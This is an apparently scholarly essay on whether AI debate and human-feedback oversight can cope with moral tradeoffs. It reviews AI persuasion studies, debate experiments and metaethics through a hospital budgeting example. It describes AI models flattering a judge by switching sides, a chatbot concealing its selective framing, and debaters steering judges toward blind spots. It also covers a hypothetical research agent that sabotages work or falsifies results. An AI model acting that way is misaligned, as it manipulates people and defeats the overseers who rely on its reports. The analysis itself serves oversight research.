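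### Are AI arguments more persuasive than human ones?

AI arguments seem able to move judgements about public policy in opposite directions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders, which the trolley study does not. People in Britain rated their agreement with one of ten policy stances from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for that stance, and then rated their agreement again.

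AI systems raised agreement with a stance by about 14 points compared with a conversation about something non-political. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points. Competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the stances they expected to argue best. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

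Agreement with a policy combines beliefs about what it would do with views about what matters, and a single rating can't separate them. Much of the persuasion in these conversations seems to have involved factual claims. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to messages of human length, sent at human speed, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Human persuaders often relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

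When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. These figures come from a different kind of question, but they are a reason not to assume that a moral view that lasts two weeks will last a year.

The experiment measured only how much persuaders could raise agreement with the chosen stances. It therefore shows that AI arguments can shift political attitudes, but not that they can shift the same attitude in either direction.

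### What happens when the arguer has an opponent?

Nobody seems to have tested debate with human judges on purely moral questions. A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no such experiment, and no consultancy experiment in the strict sense either. Lyu's first study comes close to a consultancy, since one arguer defends an assigned principle and the person can question the arguer. But it had no debate condition, so it can't show whether an opponent would have reduced the shift in moral judgements. Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges in 2026, but on questions with factual answers.

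Some of the same researchers had already tested value questions with an AI model as the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions and asked four AI models for their answers. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then argued both sides, in debates and in consultancies, to the judge, a weaker model called Claude 3.5 Haiku.

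This judge was hard to move. It saw each question eight times in consultancy, with some consultants arguing for each side. If the sides came up equally often, a judge who always agreed with the consultant would have split its verdicts evenly. This judge chose the same side of a question about 78 per cent of the time in consultancy and about 85 per cent in debates. The researchers think it was mostly following its own prior view. It may also have found the arguments for one side better every time, and the two explanations are difficult to separate without an answer key.

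The same problem affects the paper's main finding, that models argued more persuasively for the answer they had given when asked directly. AI models often give similar answers to moral questions. If the judge shared the debaters' views, a debater defending its own answer was usually also defending the judge's, and might have won for that reason.

Before some sessions, the researchers also described the judge to a model as the kind of person who would disagree with the model's own answer, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side that such a person would like. The actual judge had instructions to be objective, so this result shows how the models chose sides, not how well flattery works. Still, it suggests that a model free to choose its side may argue different positions to people with different values, even when an opponent can reply.

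### Moved or misled?

None of these experiments shows that people's new views were worse than their old ones, and Tamura and colleagues say so about their own study. The researchers could not tell whether someone who reversed a judgement had thought again and improved their view, left the thinking to the AI, gone along with it, or given in to undue pressure. Opposite shifts don't show that somebody went wrong without a further argument.

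Some details of these studies bear on whether people were misled, but none settles it. Lyu and colleagues treat persistence as a sign that people had really accepted the arguments. It may be, but a person can sincerely accept a bad argument and stay convinced for weeks. In the trolley study, people who found the question hard changed their minds more often. They may have been easily led, or they may have been responding sensibly to their own uncertainty. Older adults who reversed their footbridge verdict scored lower on nine of ten tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't. This looks more worrying, but it doesn't show that their first verdict was better.

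The Hong Kong experiment gives a stronger reason for concern about how people reached their new views. A participant who rated the manager's favouritism at 7 heard about the pressures on the manager, while one who rated it at 4 heard about the people it harmed. Both sets of considerations may be relevant, but each participant heard the set that opposed their first rating, and the chatbot hid that it was choosing between them. A participant could reasonably object to this even if their second rating was an improvement.

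It is clearest that a person was misled when the argument relied on a false statement. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. They also found that people's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

That kind of mistake is less likely in moral dilemmas, because the description stipulates what will happen. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not believe the description. Someone may refuse to sacrifice one person because they doubt that the others would survive, and a chatbot could change their judgement by removing that doubt. If people accept every stated fact and still disagree, their disagreement is about values, as in the hospital example.

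## What would make a value judgement wrong?

A bad argument can support the right answer. If an AI system recommends programme A and gives a false survival figure, a rater who believes the figure has made a mistake, but A may still be the better programme. An honest, careful argument can also lead a rater to the wrong conclusion. Researchers with an answer key can ignore the difference between a bad argument and a wrong conclusion, because they score only the conclusion. For a value tradeoff, they would first have to decide what makes a conclusion wrong, and philosophers give at least four answers.

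### Three bad arguments for programme A

In the hospital example, programme A gives 100 patients one extra year each, and programme B gives 8 patients ten extra years each. Suppose A's patients are in their eighties, B's are in their twenties, and all will soon die without treatment. Many people would say that B's patients are worse off because they have had so little life, and that fairness gives them a stronger claim. Others think a year of life counts the same whoever receives it.

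A simple way to compare these views is to multiply each year that goes to B's patients by a fairness weight, f. Programme A scores 100 and programme B scores 80f, so B scores higher if f is greater than 1.25. Someone who counts every year equally sets f at 1 and prefers A.

The system could argue for A in any of these ways:

- It could claim that A's patients would gain two years each, or 200 in total, when the trial found a gain of one.
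- It could argue that A provides more life-years, that it therefore does more good, and that the hospital should do as much good as it can.
- It could give the correct figures and describe what another year would mean to A's patients, without mentioning that B's patients are about sixty years younger.

All three are sophistry, but A might be the right choice anyway. With the correct survival figure, A still provides more life-years than B. The argument about doing more good omits the premise that only life-years matter and that everyone's count equally. Someone who believes that premise could state it, and the argument would then be valid. Leaving out the patients' ages makes no difference to someone whose f is 1.

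### Moral facts that don't depend on anyone's view

Moral realists think that one programme can be better than the other whatever anyone thinks. Terence Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, explains that a full account of such a fact need not mention anybody's attitudes, actual or hypothetical. The fact can still be about minds. Pain, for example, is bad partly because of how it feels, but on this view a cruel person's approval doesn't make it less bad.

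David Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, argues that most people are already committed to objective morality, including many who call themselves relativists. One way to check is to ask whether slavery would have been acceptable if everybody had approved of it. People who say no evidently don't think that approval makes a practice right. Enoch accepts that showing people have this commitment doesn't prove that morality is objective.

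Enoch also argues from how people should settle conflicts. A review of his book *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the argument with two people who find a stray dog, one of whom wants to look after it and the other to torture it. If they merely had different preferences, as they might about which film to watch, they should look for an impartial solution such as tossing a coin. But the person who wants to protect the dog should hold firm, so Enoch concludes that moral disagreements are not just clashes of preference. A critic can reply that people may refuse to compromise simply because they care so much about preventing cruelty, without believing in independent moral facts.

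The argument is less persuasive for the hospital, because people often let a committee or a vote settle such questions without feeling that they have betrayed a principle. A realist can also explain this, since people who are unsure which of them is right may reasonably share the decision.

On the realist account, a rater who approves A is wrong if B is better, even if every other rater agrees with her. Russ Shafer-Landau's *Moral Realism* denies that moral truth consists in agreement or in approval from some ideal standpoint. Realism gives "wrong" much the same meaning as in the reading experiments, but it doesn't give developers an answer key. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, people disagree about whether such objective goodness exists, and either way it isn't yet available as a training target.

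### What the rater would think after full reflection

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described a way to test moral views without first settling whether independent moral facts exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts with considered judgements, which she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that fit them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she can change either one. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree, after she has considered a wide range of other principles and the arguments for and against them.

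Suppose a rater prefers A because she thinks a hospital should produce as many life-years as possible. Her principle also implies that giving two million people one extra minute each is better than giving one person three extra years, because two million minutes is about 3.8 years. If she finds that absurd, she can accept it anyway or change the principle. She might decide to ignore gains of less than a month and still choose A. She might instead decide that a long gain for one person is worth more than the same number of years spread over many people. She will then choose B if she thinks one ten-year gain is worth more than 12.5 one-year gains. Either way, she has to test the new principle on further cases.

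Rawls called this "a kind of psychology" and said that it didn't presuppose objective moral truths. Irving and Askell use it more ambitiously, as a possible definition of the right answer for an AI system to aim for, which is the answer a person would give if she had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and somebody to point out her biases. On this definition, a rater can be wrong about her own values. Even if she knows every fact about the programmes and feels sure of A, she is mistaken if she would choose B after thinking it through.

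This account explains why people often see a change of mind as an improvement, and it doesn't require moral facts beyond human judgement. However, reflection may not correct a bad starting point. Someone with an unshakeable commitment to killing at random could bring all her principles into line with it. Defenders of the method compare her to a scientist who starts out certain of creationism, follows scientific procedure, and still reaches unreasonable findings. That reply defends the method, but it doesn't justify defining the right answer as whatever a person would hold in equilibrium. Under that definition, her conclusion is right for her, and calling it unreasonable requires some other standard.

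### What the rater already cares about

Subjectivists think that the right answer for a person depends on what that person values, so two people can disagree without either being wrong. This seems clearly true of some choices. The philosopher Kirwin observes that if one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut butter, it would be strange to insist that one of them is mistaken. Subjectivists extend the point to more serious questions. People differ in how much they care about fairness, and it's hard to see what fact about the world would make one level of concern correct.

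Even the strongest form of subjectivism allows people to make mistakes. A rater may choose a programme that her own values don't support because she believes a false survival figure or forgets something she cares about. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that people should test their desires by repeatedly and vividly considering the relevant facts, and that the desires that survive are rational. Unlike reflective equilibrium, his test doesn't check whether a desire fits the person's moral judgements.

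In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why a subjectivist should want such corrections. People keep a watch in working order because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right and a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's attitudes determine what is valuable for her, it's unclear why the attitudes she would have with more information should count for more than those she has now.

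A subjectivist can answer that most people want to act on accurate information, so the correction comes from their own values. This answer works well for the survival figure, because a rater who wants to add years to people's lives needs to know how many years each programme adds. It is weaker for someone who would rather not think about fairness.

Subjectivists also have to say whose values count. A rater's choice of ice cream affects only the rater, but the hospital's choice determines who lives, and the patients and taxpayers have values too. Irving and Askell say that some correct answers may depend on the community. In their example, one player hands over money and another decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be correct in one community and not in another. If the hospital should follow the values of the people it serves, a rater could sincerely report her own values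 and still give the wrong answer.

### When neither option is better

In some choices between two programmes, neither may be worse. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Her later paper *Hard Choices* (2017) illustrates the argument with lemon sorbet and apple pie. Someone tastes both and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but the taster may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. In that case, the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally tasty, because if they had been, the cream would have made the pie tastier than the sorbet.

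The same test applies to the hospital. Suppose a rater thinks that neither A nor B is better, and then learns that A can treat 101 patients for the same money. That makes A clearly better than it was. If she still doesn't think A is better than B, she can't consistently say that the two were equally good.

One could object that either A or B really is better and the rater just can't tell which. Chang replies that the same pattern appears where people have authority over the answer, such as which dessert tastes better to them or whether a week of severe pain would hurt more than a year of moderate headaches. This reply is less convincing in the hospital case, because no rater has that authority over which programme is better.

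Another objection is that the programmes can't be compared at all. Chang thinks people can choose rationally in hard cases, and that they couldn't if comparison were impossible. She also has an argument from small steps, which can be adapted to the hospital. A programme that gave one patient one extra day would clearly be worse than B, so it is comparable with B. A slight improvement shouldn't make comparison impossible, and enough of them would turn that programme into A, so A should be comparable with B too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". By similar reasoning, a single grain of sand would be a heap, because taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap.

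If A and B are on a par (neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal), a rater can approve either without going against her reasons, and she is mistaken only if she thinks one is better. RLHF can't record this, because the answer recommending A must score higher than, lower than, or the same as the answer recommending B. Equal scores don't represent parity, because a slight improvement to either answer would then put it ahead. A persuasive argument for A could therefore lead raters to choose A repeatedly, each time permissibly, and still teach the system, wrongly, that A is better.

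Parity is compatible with the other accounts because it describes how two options compare and doesn't explain what makes the comparison true. A realist could believe it is a moral fact that A and B are on a par, and a rater could reach the same conclusion after full reflection.

### Which raters are mistaken?

| Account | Approving A is wrong if | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | B is better, whatever anyone thinks | Moral argument, with no agreed way to check the result |
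| Reflective equilibrium | The rater would choose B after full reflection | The end of a process that nobody can complete |
| Subjectivism | The rater's own values favour B | The rater's values, if she knows them and they are consistent |
| Parity | Never, if the programmes are on a par, though it is wrong to think A better | Moral argument about whether they are on a par |

Suppose one rater, Maya, has an f of 1.1 and another, Tom, has an f of 1.5. On the correct figures, programme A scores 100 for both of them, while programme B scores 88 for Maya and 120 for Tom, so A is better by Maya's values and B is better by Tom's.

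If both believe that A provides 200 life-years, both will approve it. The correct figure would change Tom's verdict but not Maya's, so a subjectivist would say that only Tom chose the wrong programme. A realist who thinks that fairness is the only other consideration would say that both chose wrongly if the correct f is above 1.25, and that neither did if it is below. Someone who judges them by reflective equilibrium would need to know what weights they would give after full reflection. If the programmes are on a par, both were free to choose A, but the inflated figure may have convinced them that A was clearly better. On every account, both have a belief about survival that anyone with the trial data can show to be false.

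The argument from "more life-years" to "more good" is also faulty on every account, because its conclusion doesn't follow, whichever programme is better. A critic can point to the step where the meaning changes. Tom doesn't believe that more life-years always means more good, so if the argument persuades him, it has led him away from his own values. *Hard Choices* gives another reason to distrust the step, which is that some values may have no common unit of measurement, even when people can rank the options. Chang says that if this is widespread, models that ration health care by quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year by the patient's health, are inaccurate at best.

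Anyone can also check whether an argument mentioned the patients' ages. But whether omitting them led to a wrong verdict depends on f, and no trial can measure how much weight fairness deserves. The omission matters to Tom, who would have chosen B if he had thought about fairness, but it doesn't change which programme Maya's values favour. Another rater might learn the ages and still set f at 1. If that weight reflects her values, a subjectivist has no grounds for calling her verdict wrong. Someone who appeals to reflective equilibrium can call it wrong if further thought would raise her f above 1.25, and a realist can if the correct f is above 1.25. If Chang is right that such values lack a common unit, there may be no exact f to find.

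### Could careful reflection provide an answer key?

The answer key in the reading experiments was itself a human judgement, agreed on by people who had read the stories without a time limit. Irving and Askell suggest using answers that experts agree on, which they call "only approximate truth" but good enough for an informative experiment. One of their informal debates was about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem. Nobody has proved the answer. Both debaters believed the same one, but one of them argued against it, and all the judges identified the honest debater.

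Perhaps people with more time, correct figures and the best arguments on both sides could provide an answer key for the hospital case. They would probably catch the false figure, the change of meaning and the missing ages. If raters who approved A after a few minutes mostly chose B after a week's study, we would have good reason to distrust the quick verdicts. A subjectivist could treat the slower verdicts as a better guide to what the raters value, and someone who accepts the reflective-equilibrium account could treat them as closer to the right answer. A realist could treat them as evidence that B is better, but not as what makes it better.

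Agreement about fairness would be weaker evidence that a judgement is right than agreement about a story. Readers of a story agree because they have read the same text, and anyone who disagrees can reread the passage. People who agree about fairness may just have had similar upbringings.

Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing about right and wrong even in reflective equilibrium. When they disagree, Irving and Askell would have an AI system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but it isn't in the hospital case, where patients in both groups would die during a long delay.

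Even the same person may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she hears the arguments. Rawls accepted that the path a person's reflection takes might affect which principles she settles on. A rater who first considers the two million extra minutes may conclude that small gains don't add up, and then accept turning away 100 patients as regrettable. If she first considers turning away 100 patients to help eight, she may conclude that numbers matter most and treat the minutes as a strange exception. Both sets of views can be consistent. An AI arguer that chooses what she hears first could therefore influence her conclusions, even if everything it tells her is true.

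Expertise doesn't seem to stop the order and wording of questions from affecting people's judgements. In a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, professional philosophers showed both effects, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced them. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a thorough person would learn about order effects and allow for them, but she could know that order matters without knowing which order to trust.

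The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different conclusions should compare how they got there and ask whether either made a decision that now looks worse. This would settle some disagreements, such as when one person had relied on the false survival figure. If both lines of reasoning still look sound, Scanlon accepts that the two conclusions may be equally justified. A panel of careful judges could then correct the figures a rater relied on, but it would have no grounds for marking either Maya's 1.1 or Tom's 1.5 as an error.

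## Do results from questions with known answers carry over to value tradeoffs?

In the factual experiments, capable arguers often led judges to accept wrong answers. There is reasonably good evidence that presentation would also sway people when AI systems argue about value tradeoffs, such as those in a hospital budget. The evidence is much weaker that judges would make mistakes at similar rates, or that an opponent would similarly protect them.

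### What should carry over

The same kinds of people judge value tradeoffs and questions with known answers, so someone who picks the wrong suspect because one speech was longer will probably also be swayed by length when the subject is hospital spending. The moral chatbot experiments are consistent with this, since a few exchanges moved people towards whichever principle the researchers had assigned.

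But people's performance also depends on the task. Debate seemed to help judges who couldn't read the story, but gave no measurable help to those who could. Irving and Askell suspected that the ability a judge needs varies from question to question. There is good reason to expect that wrong arguments will sometimes persuade the same judges on value questions, but not that this will happen at the same rate as on questions with known answers.

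Presentation effects also seem likely to carry over, because arguments on any subject can vary in length, jargon and order. At least one such effect does occur on moral questions, since the order of the questions affects even professional philosophers' judgements. The effects may differ in size, though. Judges of the detective stories did little better than chance, and rhetoric may sway people more when they have little other basis for judging. A proper comparison would test the same tactic on factual and value questions with the same judges, which none of these experiments did.

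The case for carrying these results over is strongest for the factual claims within a value dispute. A rater who believes a system's false claim about how long programme A's patients would live makes the same kind of mistake as a judge who believes a false claim about a story. But even here, developers can't work out how often verdicts change from how often people believe false claims. By Tom's weights, B scores 120 and A scores 100. If the system falsely claims that A's patients gain 1.1 years each, A's score rises to 110 and Tom still chooses B. If it claims 1.3 years, A scores 130 and he switches to A. Maya chooses A whichever figure she hears. If both of them believe each figure when they hear it, there are four false beliefs but only one changed verdict.

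### Why raters might do worse

In a factual dispute, an opponent can often expose a false claim with a quotation or a calculation. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater states how many primes there are up to about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent names that half, the first debater splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge can check that, even though counting all the primes would have been impractical.

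Debaters could narrow the hospital dispute similarly. They might agree on the survival figures and the patients' ages, and find that they disagree only about whether a year for one of B's patients should count for more than 1.25 times a year for one of A's. They can't look up the answer to that question. Irving and colleagues point out that it isn't useful to debate whether a coin came up heads if the debaters can never reveal the coin.

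If the first arguer left out the patients' ages, an opponent could still mention them. The opponent could also show that a weighting leads to conclusions the rater rejects in other cases. The objection therefore applies only to the disagreement that remains after such omissions and inconsistencies have been pointed out. No experiment has measured how much remains.

Another worry is that some bad arguments take much longer to refute than to state, so a hurried rater may remember only the argument. For example, a system could write, "Every life counts the same, so treat the hundred." An opponent then has to explain that all the patients will die fairly soon under programme A, that valuing lives equally doesn't settle how to compare one year with ten, and that somebody can value lives equally and still give priority to people who have lived least.

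*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger in some forms of debate, where the arguers break a claim into smaller and smaller claims and a person judges only one of the smallest. An arguer could define a word one way in one claim and another way in the next, and someone who saw either claim alone would find nothing wrong with it.

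In the argument from "more life-years" to "more good", "good" means years of life in one claim and everything worth having in the next. According to Buhl and colleagues, letting the opponent cross-examine the arguer about earlier statements can prevent this shift in meaning, but the debate method they mainly have in mind doesn't include cross-examination.

Neither problem is unique to value questions. A critic of a mathematical solution also needs space to explain a subtle error, and Kenton's group found that strict word limits got in the way. Value disputes also have slogans on both sides, such as "ten years is a life and one year is a delay", but on a factual question a debater can sometimes end an exchange of slogans by quoting the right sentence from the story.

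### Is a moral argument easier to check than to make?

Developers train systems on human approval partly because people can often judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Irving and colleagues compare this to a distinction in computer science between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose answers it can check quickly. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

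Debate extends the idea to answers that people can't check on their own. A rater may miss a flaw but recognise it once an opponent points it out. If the supposed flaw is doubtful, the first debater can criticise the criticism, and so on. The UK's AISI describes the general aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

Parts of a moral argument are easier to check than to produce. Checking a survival figure is easier than running the trial, and a rater can more easily spot a change in the meaning of "good" once somebody has underlined the word. She can also test a principle against an example she wouldn't have thought of. Few people would think to compare two million patients who each gain a minute with one person who gains three years, but most can say straight away which they would rather help.

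The weighting is different because, to check the claim that fairness deserves a weight above 1.25, the rater has to decide how much fairness matters, which is the task she started with. Other examples can help her, but an arguer for A will choose examples that make large numbers seem important, and an arguer for B will choose different ones. Each example is easy to judge by itself, but deciding which ones should guide the verdict may be as hard as the original question.

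The same difficulty affects objections. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay, considers training an AI system to argue against proposed options. It points out that, with no source of truth to separate real objections from fake ones, the system might learn to talk people out of almost anything. The essay therefore assumes that every bad argument, including every bad objection, has some explanation of why it is bad. That assumption is fairly plausible for a false figure or an invalid step. Even if it also holds for moral arguments, the explanation may be too long for the rater to read in the time available, and the rater may find a bad reply to it more convincing.

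Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting. The claim that lying is harder has to be reworded before anyone can test it on a value tradeoff. One version could be that defending a weighting the rater would reject on reflection is harder than showing her why she would reject it. That version relies on one of the disputed accounts of moral error, and nobody seems to have tested it with human judges.

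### Why raters might do better

A judge who hasn't read a story can't know how it ends, but a hospital rater may know without expert help that she cares about people who have lived only a short time. The holiday example in "AI safety via debate" depends on this kind of knowledge. If a traveller can correctly rank any two destinations, a debate can find the best one even if each side only names a place, because a debater who names a worse place will lose to an opponent who names a better one.

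That reasoning holds only if people's rankings don't depend on who spoke last. The chatbot experiments are evidence against this, because two or three exchanges about each dilemma shouldn't have moved people much if they were applying fixed weights. People may know roughly what they care about but not how much they care about each thing, which they need to know to make a tradeoff. The rater is also choosing for patients who have values of their own, so knowing her own values may not be enough.

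A second reason for optimism is that value disputes may involve less hidden evidence. Consultants in the story experiments misled judges mainly by leaving out passages, a tactic that would be harder to use on a rater who had all the trial data. But an arguer can leave out a consideration as easily as a fact, as the Hong Kong chatbot did.

An opponent would also be less useful if less evidence were hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found only mixed benefits from debate, compared with answering directly, when the judge had all the text the arguers had. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it must change an existing belief. A rater with all the facts may therefore be safer with a lone adviser than the story judges were, and may gain less from hearing a second one.

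Strong moral convictions might also protect people. The logistic model from the detective-story experiment predicts smaller shifts among people who have almost made up their minds. In that model, a rhetorical tactic that raises an undecided rater's chance of choosing A from 50 to 58.6 per cent, about the average effect in the experiment, would raise a 10 per cent chance only to about 13.6 per cent.

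The experiments offer little direct evidence about conviction, and Carro's comparison of confident and unsure judges was inconclusive. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deans-Browne and Singmann, whose title reports that people's judgments of everyday arguments depend more on their prior beliefs than on the arguments' quality. If that is true of moral arguments, people with firm views will resist both good and bad arguments against those views, and may accept bad arguments for them.

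Firm convictions are least likely to help people resist wrong arguments about contested tradeoffs. Most people would reject a clever argument for slavery without needing to find the flaw. Far fewer have a settled view on how many one-year gains are worth one ten-year gain. In the trolley study, people who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their verdicts.

### What researchers use the answer key for

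These arguments would be easier to settle if researchers could run the same experiment on value tradeoffs, but the experiment requires an answer key. Researchers use the key to identify the misleading side, score verdicts, pay judges for accuracy, and teach them through feedback.

Without an answer key, experimenters can still assign one arguer to programme A and another to programme B and measure how far each one moves the rater, but they can't say which arguer is defending the wrong answer. If quoting a patient's story makes raters more likely to choose A, the experimenters don't know whether the story draws attention to something important or distracts from something more important.

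For the same reason, researchers can't score judges' decisions on value questions. Michael's group could report that judges accepted 40 per cent of the wrong answers defended by human consultants. On the hospital question, researchers could report only the share of recommendations that raters accepted, without knowing whether it was far too high or far too low.

Payment for correct answers is hard to replace when a question has no known answer. Developers could pay raters for agreeing with one another, but that gives raters a reason to report the answer they expect from others, even when they disagree with it. Suppose Tom prefers B and expects 70 per cent of the other raters to choose A. If he is paid a dollar for matching a randomly chosen rater, he can expect to earn 70 cents on average by reporting A and 30 cents by reporting his real view.

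Michael and colleagues recommend giving skilled judges continuous feedback and training them to match their confidence to how often they are right (calibration). They also recommend practice on hard questions where people hold strong but inaccurate beliefs. To do this for value tradeoffs, a trainer would first have to decide which beliefs are inaccurate. Raters could instead practise on factual questions before moving to value questions. Some habits might carry over, such as asking what an arguer has left out, but these experiments don't test whether they do.

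Khan's judges got no feedback after their initial training and still did better with debate than with consultancy. Researchers could go further by asking judges factual questions without giving them feedback or paying them for accuracy. These conditions would be closer to those of someone rating answers to value questions, and the researchers could still use the answer key to count how many more mistakes judges make.

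Without all four uses, researchers still have the arguments, the verdicts and some logic. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) shows one way to use these. The researchers ran 60 debates between different AI models and asked a panel of AI judges who had won. They had no human experts to check the panel's accuracy, so they didn't rely on its decisions for their main findings. Instead, they had models debate copies of themselves, where each side's chance of winning must be 50 per cent. If both copies expect to win, the model is overconfident. Researchers can reach that conclusion without an answer key, but it doesn't show which side had the better case.

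RLHF doesn't need an answer key, because a reward model learns from raters' choices whether or not anyone can score them. Training can therefore run as smoothly on value questions as on factual ones. The only difference is that developers have no answer key to help them notice when raters are being misled.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Developers collect many ratings partly because they hope individual mistakes will cancel out, which works when the mistakes are random. Suppose three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right when two or three of them are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each judge is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 57.5 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 42.5 per cent.

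Adding independent judges makes the majority more reliable if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time if each judge has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and about 16 per cent of the time if each has a 45 per cent chance. On a factual question, researchers can use the answer key to find out which case they are in. On a value tradeoff they see only that 55 per cent of raters chose A, and can't tell whether the majority is right.

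A bias that raters share has the same effect in training. Suppose raters would split evenly between A and B, but a more polished case for A raises its support to 58.6 per cent. With 100 raters, chance would typically move the result by about 5 points. With 10,000, chance would move it by only about half a point, but the 8.6 points due to the polish would remain. Collecting more ratings would therefore make developers more certain of a preference that the polished argument created.

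### Leaving value judgements out

Buhl and colleagues rely on the difference between random and systematic error in their safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They consider an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate and try to show that it is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.

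Buhl and colleagues want to use the agent on questions whose answers nobody can verify directly, so they compare debate with an imaginary process that would be far too large to run in practice. It would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have human judges, or a model imitating them, decide each line of argument. They assume that this process would mostly reach the truth, and they want a proof that a much shorter debate would reach nearly the same answers.

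The comparison fails if the human judges are systematically wrong, since the imaginary process would then be wrong too. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out" during training. They worry about systematic errors, for example when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions, and propose trial debates to find out how common such errors are. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with the truth, though judges who do well there might do badly on questions that nobody can verify. Researchers could check whether judges show known biases on those questions, but might miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to say how much systematic error would be acceptable.

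They exclude value judgements. Their agent would handle conceptual and empirical questions, such as which rule software should use to store context. They expect moral and emotional bias to be less common on such questions, which seems right, because few people have moral feelings about storage rules. They still expect reasoning failures and other cognitive biases, and think that getting good human judgements will be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

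The restriction makes sense for the safety case, but it means the case gives no support for using debate on the hospital question. Adding value judgements would bring back the biases the restriction was meant to reduce, on questions where researchers can't check the verdicts of trial debates against the truth.

They also need the final answer to stay the same when its input probabilities change slightly, which would cause trouble too. In the hospital example, a fairness weight of 1.24 gives B a score of 99.2 and favours A, while 1.26 gives B 100.8 and favours B. Many contested tradeoffs are probably this close. The debate method that Buhl and colleagues prefer gives no answer to such questions. That may be the most honest response, but the hospital still has to fund one of the programmes.

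In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to make debate tolerate some systematic error. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that no one knows which ones. One debater argues for a claim, and the opponent may overrule the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. To win, the first debater needs an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of human answers.

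A low error rate on ordinary questions does not guarantee a low error rate in debate, even on factual questions, because debaters can influence which questions the judge must answer. Suppose people are wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet. Debaters trained to win may learn to steer the argument towards that 1 per cent, until it makes up half of the questions they put to the judge. The judge will then be wrong at least half the time, despite being as competent as before.

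In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asks how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replies that a team with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it a little. He admits this option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by usefulness rather than safety. The first option won't help with value questions on which careful people still disagree.

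### Would a jury help?

Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist on AISI's alignment team, proposed juries as a partial remedy for systematic error in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at Cambridge. He worries that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Having several jurors helps if their errors are relatively uncorrelated, because few will share any one blind spot, but a vote can amplify a bias they have in common.

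A majority vote can raise accuracy overall while lowering it on questions where jurors share a bias. Suppose each juror is right 65 per cent of the time on three-quarters of questions, and 25 per cent of the time on the remaining quarter, where they share a bias. Each juror is then right 55 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 57.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 15.6 per cent of the time on the biased quarter. Debaters who learned to steer towards those questions would do better against the jury than against one juror.

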